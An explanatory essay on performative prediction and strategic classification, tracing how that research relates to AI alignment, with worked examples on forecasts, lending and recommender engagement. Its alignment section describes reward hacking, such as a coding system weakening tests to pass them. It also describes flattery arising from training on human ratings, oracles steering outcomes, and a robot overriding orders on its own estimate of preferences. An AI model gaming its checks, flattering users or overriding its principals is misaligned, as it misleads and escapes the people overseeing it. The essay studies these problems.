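# How performative prediction and strategic learning researchers have engaged with AI safety

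## Performative prediction, strategic classification and AI alignment: the basic ideas

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. When a navigation app sends drivers down an empty road, the road fills up. When a bank judges a borrower risky, it charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Strategic classification, an older and narrower field, studies people who spend money or effort to change the information a model uses about them in order to get a better decision. AI alignment, part of the wider field of AI safety, is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

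*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the standard model of people gaming a classifier. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the more general field of the same name. Both are relevant to alignment because one can usually improve a score by doing what it is meant to measure, but sometimes also by changing what it actually measures.

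### A forecast that changes the event

Suppose a website forecasts whether crowdfunding campaigns will reach their targets. All the campaigns are alike, so the site publishes a single forecast q of the probability of success. Backers pledge more readily when the forecast is high, which makes the true probability of success 0.3 + 0.5q. Three in ten campaigns succeed if the site announces 0, and eight in ten if it announces 1. The site's loss on each campaign is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

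Ordinary supervised learning cannot represent the term 0.5q, because it assumes one fixed distribution of data and looks for the model with the lowest average loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues keep the rest of this set-up but replace the fixed distribution with a **distribution map**, a function D that gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of data that results from deploying it. (The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) For the website, the model is q, and D(q) is a coin that lands on "success" with probability 0.3 + 0.5q.

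The map records that the data respond to the model, but not why. It also has no memory, so a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what the firm deployed before it. Real populations respond more slowly, and earlier models still affect them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes versions of the map with memory. The definitions below need only the simple form.

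Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D. The **performative risk** of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model appears twice, once as the thing under test and once as a cause of the test data. For the website, success costs (1 − q)² and has probability 0.3 + 0.5q, while failure costs q² and has probability 0.7 − 0.5q. Multiply out and nearly everything cancels:

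PR(q) = (0.3 + 0.5q)(1 − q)² + (0.7 − 0.5q)q² = 0.3 − 0.1q.

So the loss falls steadily as the announcement rises, and nothing special happens at the announcement that is actually true.

Perdomo and colleagues define two senses in which a model can be good here. A model θ_PS is **performatively stable** if no other model has lower risk on the data that θ_PS produces, that is, if Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every θ. A model θ_PO is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it produces itself: Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

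Under squared error, the best fit to any set of outcomes is their average, so the stable forecast solves q = 0.3 + 0.5q, which gives 0.6. This forecast is a fixed point because it is still accurate after people have heard it: when the site announces 60%, 60% of campaigns succeed. The optimal forecast is 1. Announcing certain success raises the true probability only to 0.8, so one in five campaigns still fails, but the loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 0.6.

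**Retraining** is what firms do when they notice that their data have shifted. They fit a new model to the latest data, deploy it, wait for the data to shift again, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised procedure repeated risk minimization. A website that starts by announcing 0 sees 30% of campaigns succeed, announces 0.3, sees 45% succeed, and so on:

| Announced q | True probability | Expected loss |
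|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.2475 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Retraining does not change a stable model, which is the main appeal of stability. A firm can also test for stability easily, by collecting data under its current model and checking whether any other model would fit them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data the firm sees there never contradict its model. Optimality is much harder to verify, because the firm would have to know what data every other model would have produced, and it sees data only from models it has deployed.

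### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges. It involves three quantities.

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* in the model: it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ, so any move away from the best fit has a definite price.
- The loss is *β-smooth*: when a data point moves by some distance, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that distance. (The original theorem asks the same of changes in the model.)
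- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*: when the model's parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least total work (probability times distance carried) that turns one distribution into the other.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

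If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the new best fit lies at most εβ/γ from the old one. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the gap between any two starting models, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

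For the website, the slope of (y − q)² is 2(q − y), where y is the outcome, so γ and β both equal 2 and their ratio is 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees that the distance to 0.6 at least halves each time. Here it exactly halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075.

The threshold is tight. If people rush to whatever the forecaster calls unlikely, so that a forecast of q makes the true probability 1 − q, the sensitivity is exactly 1. A stable forecast exists at 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0 and retrains will announce 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail in this way if any one of the three conditions does not hold. For instance, convexity without strong convexity is not enough, however weakly the model affects the data.

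The condition may not hold in practice for some of the decisions that matter most. Schools, hospitals and welfare offices commonly act when a predicted score crosses a cutoff, so a person just below the line gets help that a person just above it does not. A tiny change in the model can then cause a jump in outcomes, which no finite ε can bound. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra support. With such jumps, a stable model may not exist. In an example from the original paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more and 1 if it is less, so every forecast is wrong and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1.

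Without jumps, the problem can still be hard above the threshold. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even for quadratic losses and linear shifts, which are among the simplest cases. The result is about the worst case for models with many parameters. When the model is a single number like q, one can search for the crossing point.

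Farina and Perdomo got around both obstacles by letting the firm randomise. They take any learning algorithm whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight (a *no-regret* algorithm), run it for a number of rounds, and pick at random among the models it produced. That mixture is close to stable for any distribution map, even one with jumps. In the example with no stable point, a forecaster who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 sees the outcome 1 half the time and 0 the other half, with a loss of about 0.26. The best single forecast on the same data, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25, so the forecaster would gain almost nothing by switching to it.

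A stable model can still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, when the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. For the website, this bound is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.4, both large on a scale from 0 to 1. *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a conference tutorial by Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), gives a more troubling case. Adapted to the website, it amounts to a true probability of 0.1 + 0.8q. The theorem applies because 0.8 is below 1, and retraining converges to 0.5. But 0.5 is the worst possible announcement, with a loss of 0.25, while announcing either 0 or 1 gives a loss of 0.10. If the site starts at 0.9, its loss rises each time it retrains.

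### Learning and steering

Why does the website gain by announcing 1? Hardt and Mendler-Dünner answer by splitting performative risk in two. Let φ be the model now in use, which produces the current data, and let θ be a model that might replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the data as they are. Reducing it is **learning**, as in ordinary machine learning. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, and making it negative is **steering**. The equation is a tautology, since two of its terms cancel, but it separates learning from steering, which a single accuracy figure combines.

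If the website has been announcing 0.6, it can lower its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.20 by announcing 1 instead. On current data the loss from announcing 1 would be 0.40, but the announcement also raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, which contributes −0.20 in the bracket. Expected squared error equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability plus the unpredictability of the event itself, which is p(1 − p) for an event of probability p. Announcing 1 creates a gap of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but reduces the event's unpredictability from 0.24 to 0.16.

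Steering can also happen by accident and hurt the firm. When the site first moves its forecast from 0 to 0.3, the loss is 0.21 on the old data but 0.27 after deployment. The loss rises because announcing the forecast pushes the event's probability towards one half, where the event is hardest to predict.

A site that only retrains will never discover that 1 is the better announcement, because each round compares forecasts on data that are already fixed. To find it, someone has to try different announcements on the public and keep those with the lowest error once the public has reacted, or model the public's reaction and optimise against the model. The same formula for error therefore leads to an honest 0.6 or an inflated 1, depending on whether training reduces error on fixed data or on the data that the announcement itself produces.

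The mathematics does not settle whether steering is bad. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that the schools can intervene. The prediction is meant to change the outcome, so a correct forecast of failure is a disappointment. But performative risk measures only prediction error. A model that correctly predicts which pupils will fail gets the same perfect score as one that correctly predicts that every pupil will graduate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that, on a commercial platform, learning means finding out what consumers like, while steering means pushing their consumption towards whatever suits the platform's objective. How much a firm can steer consumers depends on its reach, which later work measures as performative power.

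### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a firm ("Jury") and a person ("Contestant"). The firm moves first by publishing a classifier f, which accepts or rejects each person based on features x. The person then sees f and may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person will change x to be accepted if doing so costs less than 2, but not if it costs more. The firm wants its decisions to match what each person deserved on the *original* features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move knowing that the follower will choose the best response.

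Their example is a school that notices that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose that children from households with 50 or more books are qualified, and that books are expensive enough that a family will buy at most 19 to get a child admitted. If the school sets the threshold at 50 books, every household with 31 or more gets in. If it sets the threshold at 69, households with 49 or fewer give up, those with 50 or more buy any books they still need, and the school makes no errors. But qualified families with fewer than 69 books must buy books they do not want, a cost that researchers later named social burden.

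Perdomo and colleagues show that the game is a special case of a distribution map by describing how its data are generated. They draw a person with features x and true label y from the original population, let the person choose the x′ that maximises the benefit from the classifier minus the cost of the change, and output the pair (x′, y), leaving the label unchanged. This procedure assigns one data distribution to each classifier the firm might publish, so it defines a distribution map. The firm's best strategy in the game, the Stackelberg equilibrium, is therefore the performatively optimal model.

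Stability means something different here too. Suppose that equal numbers of households own each number of books, and that the school starts by requiring 50 and refits its rule each year after learning which of that year's applicants were qualified. Of the applicants who show exactly 50 books, 19 in 20 are unqualified, so the school raises the bar to 51. It keeps raising the bar one book at a time until it stops near 60, where just over half of the applicants who show exactly the required number are qualified, and rejecting them all would increase its errors. This rule is stable, but it still admits every unqualified household with 41 to 49 books. A school that anticipated how applicants would respond would have set the bar at 69 from the start.

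Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe strategic classification as performative prediction plus a model of individual behaviour. That model lets a firm compute people's reactions before it deploys anything, provided that it has their motives and costs right. Performative prediction has no such model and considers only how sensitive the data are to predictions, so it also covers cases in which nobody is gaming anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. They give the counterexample of drivers who follow a traffic forecast onto a clear road without manipulating anyone.

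### Alignment, reward hacking and oracle AI

*AI alignment* becomes harder as systems become more capable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define misalignment as producing outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes that developers and users do not intend. They suspect that two stages of training contribute to it. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then often train it further on human ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the rater. A familiar result is flattery, where the system tells people what they would like to hear, sometimes confirming a dangerous belief when they are in a fragile state.

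*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. If a coding system earns reward whenever a program passes its tests, then repairing the program and weakening the tests earn the same reward. The system does not need to scheme, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The attic of unread books is similar, except that there people exploit a rule that a model applies to them, whereas in reward hacking the AI system exploits a rule that people apply to it. Whether a given trick counts as a hack depends on what the designers wanted. If the owners of the crowdfunding site want accuracy, announcing 1 is a hack, but if they wanted more campaigns to succeed, they may be happy with it.

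An *oracle AI* is a proposed system that only answers questions or makes predictions and does not act on its own. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) for the idea. Such a system seems easier to control than one that also acts, but it can still affect the world because people respond to its predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises two worries about this. First, an oracle that maximised its long-run accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. Second, an oracle that gave only correct predictions might still face several that would each come true if announced, such as a bank run or calm, and it would then in effect be choosing which future to bring about. Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive behind the first worry by training their predictor on a fixed set of data and never using the consequences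 of its deployed predictions as a reward.

The website that announces 1 is a simple oracle that can only publish a number, yet it scores better by changing the event than by describing it truthfully. Its objective, squared error, was a reasonable choice because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects to score best by reporting its true belief.

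## Strategic classification at Berkeley and Cornell, 2016 to 2020

Banks and credit bureaus have long kept their formulas secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy works for long, because outsiders can often reconstruct a rule by watching whom it accepts. Regulators also sometimes require disclosure. In *Strategic Classification*, which circulated in 2015 and appeared at a conference in 2016, the researchers therefore asked whether a firm could publish its classifier and still do about as well as a firm that hides it.

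The answer depends on what it costs people to change their features. In the favourable case the cost is *separable*. In the simplest version of this, each set of features x has a price g(x), and moving from x to y costs the difference, or nothing if y is cheaper:

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}.

In the books example, an applicant will aim for the cheapest features that the classifier accepts, so any two classifiers whose cheapest accepted features cost the same will accept the same people. The firm therefore loses nothing by ranking everyone by the price of their features and choosing a single cutoff, which it can find quickly from a sample of labelled cases. This works even when the true line between qualified and unqualified people is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn.

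The problem is much harder for arbitrary costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can get close to the best classifier unless P = NP, even if the firm knows every person's true label. Anagnostides and colleagues later showed that a firm cannot efficiently find even a local optimum unless P = PLS, another equality that few computer scientists believe.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. A spammer loses a lot by removing a link, which is often the point of the message, but almost nothing by adding words. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one that ignored gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimates were somewhat wrong. However, the researchers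 simulated the spammers' reactions with their own formula, so the experiment shows that the method tolerates errors in the estimates but is little evidence of how real spammers behave.

Few people mind if a filter makes spammers' work harder. But the paper's opening example was school admissions, where the same objective, accuracy after people game the classifier, gives no weight to the money a qualified family spends on books it doesn't read.

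### Social burden

By 2018 Hardt was at Berkeley. With Smitha Milli, John Miller and the robotics researcher Anca Dragan, he went back to the model and added up what it cost the people on the other side. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, which they presented in January 2019 at the main conference on fairness in machine learning, define the burden on one person as the least that person must spend to get a positive decision. The **social burden** of a classifier f is the average of this over qualified people, those with y = 1:

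B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts | y = 1 ].

The definition includes the cost of acceptance even for people who would give up rather than incur it. Milli and colleagues preferred this definition to measuring people's actual gains and losses because it does not assume that everyone responds optimally to the rule.

Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true credit score is above 600. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, and raising a score by 50 points costs 1, so applicants will raise their scores by at most 100 points. (The 2019 version of the model makes acceptance worth 1, which changes only the units.) With a cutoff of 600, the lender accepts everyone whose true score is above 500. Raising the cutoff to 700 eliminates the lender's mistakes, because only people with true scores above 600 will raise their scores enough to reach it. But qualified applicants below 700 must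 now raise their scores too, at a cost of 2 for someone at 600 and 1 for someone at 650. If people are spread evenly, the average cost for those between 600 and 700 is 1.

To see what happens in between, take 300 applicants spread evenly from 500 to 800, of whom the 200 above 600 are qualified.

| Bar | Unqualified admitted | Qualified turned away | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
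| 650 | 50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 750 | 0 | 50 | 1.125 |

The burden at 700 is 0.5 rather than 1 because half of the qualified applicants already score above 700 and bear no burden. Moving the bar from 650 to 700 removes as many errors as moving it from 600 to 650, but adds three times as much burden. A higher bar increases both the number of qualified applicants who bear a burden and the burden on each of them.

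Milli and colleagues prove a general version of the trade-off. They assume that costs are *outcome monotonic*, meaning that looking more likely to succeed takes more work and looking less likely takes none. Then every classifier is equivalent to a bar on the probability of success. As the bar rises, the institution's accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. So any gain in accuracy over a rule that ignores gaming comes with a higher burden. Of all the sensible choices, the Stackelberg equilibrium, which earlier researchers had aimed for, puts the highest burden on qualified people. In the example, the sensible choices run from 600 to 700, since a bar above 700 is worse for everybody.

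The theorem doesn't determine which point in that range to choose. An aid agency that uses a classifier after a flood has reason to choose a middle point, because people who need help may be unable to afford to prove it, while every false claim uses up scarce supplies. Milli and colleagues also point out that a Nash equilibrium, which here amounts to a performatively stable rule, can impose less burden than the Stackelberg rule. With the lender's numbers, any bar from 650 to 700 is stable. A lender that starts at 600 and keeps refitting its rule, as the school did with its book requirement, would stop near 650, with half the possible errors and a quarter of the maximum burden.

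### Unequal burdens and the credit-score data

The burden can also be heavier for one group than for another. Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' social burdens the *social gap*, and they give two conditions under which it grows as the classifier becomes stricter.

In the first, qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified. Suppose that group A's qualified applicants are spread between 600 and 800 while group B's all lie between 600 and 700. A bar of 650 imposes a burden of 0.125 on A and 0.25 on B. A bar of 700 imposes 0.5 on A and 1 on B, so the gap goes from 0.125 to 0.5. One way this can arise is through features that mean different things in different groups. Grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant who learned English late will make some too. (The theorem needs a further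 technical condition on costs, which costs proportional to distance satisfy.)

The second condition is that changing one's features costs one group more, which can be true even when the groups have identical scores. If each 50 points costs group B 1.5 instead of 1, B's burden is 1.5 times A's at every bar, and at a bar of 700 the gap is 0.25. B's qualified applicants with scores below about 633 would then give up, because reaching the bar would cost them more than the loan is worth. A rule can therefore treat groups unequally even when their data are the same, because one group can game it more easily. Most earlier work on fairness had looked for harm in differences between groups' data.

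Milli and colleagues tested the first condition on 301,536 credit scores of black and white Americans, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for a prime-rate loan. A borrower counted as defaulting after falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Among people who repaid, black borrowers had lower scores than white borrowers across the whole distribution, as the theorem requires. The researchers then assumed that each point of score costs a fixed amount α to gain, and calculated the gap for every possible bar. The gap always widened as the bar rose, and it widened faster when α was larger or when they assumed that points cost black borrowers more.

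If each added point takes the same effort, α, the gap between the two groups' burdens is α times the area between their cumulative score curves below the bar. The curves come from real borrowers, but α is an assumption, and the study did not observe anyone raising a score. The data therefore show that a stricter bar would weigh more heavily on creditworthy black borrowers if points took everyone about the same effort, but not how heavily. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) applies the measure to *recourse*, the advice a system gives rejected people about what to change, and shows that accepting qualified people at equal rates in each group does not guarantee that the groups' burdens will be close.

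### When acceptance does the harm

Lenders can also hurt people by approving loans, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than one who never got the loan. Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues, all at Berkeley, used this fact in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) to question the rules that fairness researchers were proposing. One such rule, demographic parity, requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group. Another, equality of opportunity, requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. Researchers generally assumed that such rules help the group they protect.

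Liu and colleagues follow the population for one step after the decision. Let π(x) be the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the average change in score that a loan brings them. The group's average score then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 will repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.5. Without a lending rule, the bank lends only to the first 20, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. If a rule makes the bank lend to the 50 people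 most likely to repay, the average rises by 8.5. Each further borrower loses 25 points on average, so the group's average gain falls back to 7 points at 56 loans and to zero at 84. If all 100 people get loans, the average score falls by 4.

Liu and colleagues call this shape the outcome curve, and prove that it rises to a single peak and then falls, though the rise or the fall may be missing. Both fairness rules can put a group anywhere on the curve, and in some settings demographic parity leads to a decline while equality of opportunity does not. A bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline, on the mild assumption that it is at least as cautious about a loan as the borrower ought to be. In the example, however, such a bank stops well short of the peak, so the group gains less than it could. If the bank underestimates how many in the group will repay, it lends too little to begin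 with, and a fairness rule is less likely to make it lend too much. Experiments on credit scores from 2003, using several models of profit and score change, agreed with the theory.

The model assumes that rejection leaves a score unchanged, and it covers only one round. Within those limits the objection is hard to answer, because a rule about who gets loans is only a proxy for people's welfare, and a bank can satisfy the rule while making them worse off. Liu and colleagues suggest that an institution that can predict Δ(x) well should aim directly at the group's outcomes. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, later built a similar algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a harmful classifier below a level the user sets. A survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), treats the 2018 paper as an example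 of performative prediction that predates the formal framework.

### Effort that improves people

In the school example, buying books doesn't help the child. Milli and colleagues made the same assumption about borrowers, and acknowledged that the burden on qualified people might be acceptable if the rule also led unqualified people to improve. At Cornell, Kleinberg and Raghavan had already studied when a rule can lead people to improve, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018).

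In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Effort turns into features at known rates, and the evaluator sees only the features. For instance, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both by studying, raise the test score by cheating, or raise the homework score by copying from the internet. If an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, then dishonesty is the faster way to raise either score alone.

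Yet the teacher can still get the student to study. Matching the gains from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes studying the better choice. If cheating and copying each yielded 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes, and no weighting would get the student to study.

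Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this comparison determines in general whether a reasonable rule, meaning one that never penalizes a higher score, can elicit the desired effort. If a person can swap that effort for less effort elsewhere without lowering any feature, no reasonable rule can elicit it. If no such swap exists, a simple weighted sum of the features can, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. Choosing the best among many acceptable mixtures of effort is NP-hard in general.

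The student in the model is just something that maximises a score with limited effort, so the theorem would apply equally to an AI system in training. Such a system could put its effort into repairing a program or into weakening the program's tests. Under the theorem, a developer who adds a second check can sometimes make honest repair the way to pass both with the least effort, even if each check alone is easier to cheat. The analogy is limited because the evaluator must know every available action and how much it raises the score. A teacher may have a fair idea of how students cheat, whereas reward hacking often takes developers by surprise. Kleinberg and Raghavan themselves looked to economics, where the same problem appears when an employer cannot watch an employee work, and to research on schools that teach to the test. They also mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's worry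 that families may avoid help they need if a child-welfare agency's risk score counts their past use of food stamps or public housing.

### Gaming as a causal question

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) bases its account of gaming on the point that knowing which effort is worth rewarding requires knowing what causes what. In its example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This improves their skills if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants' skills stay the same and their contributions become a less reliable sign of skill. The company's historical data could look the same in both cases.

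Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as the average quality of people after they have responded to it, minus their average quality before:

I(f) = E[Y after responding to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Which one it encourages depends on how hard features are to change as well as on which features cause quality. Avoiding features that don't cause quality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for encouraging improvement. For example, if open-source work has no effect on skill but is much easier for people who have learned to program, a company that looks only at open-source work may still induce people to learn programming, because that is the easiest way to build a good record.

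Their main theorem is that designing a rule with I(f) above zero is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the data. The argument starts with a hypothetical method that can always find such a rule or report that none exists. If applicants can change only their open-source contributions, the method will find a rule exactly when contributions cause skill. With enough tests of this kind, one could map out the causes, which is often impossible from observational data alone. The work on incentives for effort avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the evaluator already knows which actions lead to improvement.

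Miller and colleagues show that the same problem affects the 2019 paper, which three of the same people co-wrote. That paper's trade-off between accuracy and social burden depends on outcome monotonic costs, which tie the cost of a change to a person's chance of success. Constructing such a cost function requires knowing the causal structure. The trade-off theorem still holds when its assumption does, but an institution cannot check the assumption from its data alone.

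Miller and colleagues note that the terms "improvement" and "gaming" usually reflect the point of view of whoever runs the system, and that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling decisions about themselves even when they do not improve. Later work added causality to the standard model. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the assumption that true outcomes stay fixed when features change, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) uses a causal graph to study the Cornell question about effort. Rosenfeld's conference tutorial *Strategic ML* (2024) still listed fixed outcomes among the standard model's assumptions, along with an institution that cares only about accuracy.

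### The alignment work next door

While Milli and Dragan were working on social burden, they were also writing about AI alignment with Stuart Russell, who had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Their paper with him and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), considers a robot that is trying to serve a person but does not know exactly what the person wants. The robot can follow every order, or it can treat orders as evidence about the person's preferences and act on its best estimate of them. Because people make mistakes, a robot with a good model of the person will do better by sometimes disobeying. But a robot whose model omits something the person cares about will disobey too often, and may do worse than one that follows every order. A robot whose model includes things the person does not care about errs towards obedience, but still does better than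 one that always obeys.

The paper also proposes a safeguard. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If it would refuse that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

An institution classifying people and a robot serving its owner both have to infer something hidden, a qualification or a preference, from a person's behaviour. Both can make bad decisions when their model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues advise a similar kind of caution for institutions that are unsure how well people can game a rule, which they say should raise the bar gradually instead of going straight to the theoretical optimum. But the conflict differs, because a lender's applicants want a loan whether or not they deserve one, so the lender has reason to distrust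 what they show it. The robot's owner has no reason to deceive it, and the danger is that the robot will override the owner because of a bad estimate.

The papers on strategic classification did not make this comparison. Neither Hardt and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues cite alignment research, although two of the researchers who wrote the 2019 paper were doing such research at the same university. The causal paper comes a little closer. In their review of related work, Miller and colleagues say they study the incentives a classifier gives to the people it judges, and in the same sentence they cite a 2019 paper by DeepMind safety researcher Tom Everitt and others that used causal models to study the decision-maker's incentives.

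## Recommender systems as a common problem, 2019 to 2025

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Most rank items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the person is to click, reply or keep watching. A system can raise engagement by learning what people want or by changing what they want. Researchers in performative prediction see the second method as steering, where the data being shifted are people's tastes. To alignment researchers, it looks like reward hacking by systems that millions of people already use.

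Engagement can also mislead a platform even if its users never change, because people click on things they later regret. Researchers who had worked on strategic classification started with this simpler problem.

### What a click is worth

People sometimes reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it just to see whether it is worth reading. Platforms usually combine such responses into one score, using weights that somebody has to choose. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to learn from data how strongly each response indicates value. They worked with Twitter, where Milli was an intern and Hardt a paid consultant. They treated value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and proposed ranking items by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything the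 user did.

Since nobody observes V, the method needs an *anchor*, a response whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. The researchers chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Let A record whether the user pressed the button, and let b be any combination of the other responses. Then

P(A, b) = P(A | b, V = 0) P(b, V = 0) + P(A | b, V = 1) P(b, V = 1).

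This gives two equations, one for users who pressed the button and one for users who did not, in two unknowns, P(b, V = 0) and P(b, V = 1). The equations have a single solution if the designer knows how often people press the button on items they value and on items they don't, and the two rates differ.

Suppose people press the button on 10% of the notifications they do not value. If they press it on 3% of the notifications they click, then 30% of the clicked notifications were unwanted, and the probability that a person values a notification they clicked is 0.7. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they reply to, the probability that they value one they replied to is 0.9.

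The one-in-ten rate is also unknown in practice. To estimate it, the researchers compared notifications Twitter sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this step heuristic, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons other than users valuing the notifications.

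With three days of data, the model's estimated probability of value was 0.65 after a click, 0.84 after a click on a link, and 0.93 after a reply. A simpler version gave 0.32 for a click, which would make a click evidence *against* value, since the model starts from 0.5. People tend to open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, and the researchers got the higher estimates after adding this relationship to the model. The evidence for the final version is modest because it rests on the answers looking sensible to the researchers, who had revised the model when earlier answers did not. Milli, Belli and Hardt name user surveys as a further check but do not report one. They thank Tom Everitt for comments on a draft.

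### Users who want two things at once

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a gap between engagement and value can arise even if a platform wants only to please its users and doesn't care about advertising revenue. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

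In their model, a user is made up of two decision-makers. After each item, the impulsive "system 1" goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs it W, the value of doing something else with the time. The user's expected benefit from a visit is

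E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of items consumed is

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

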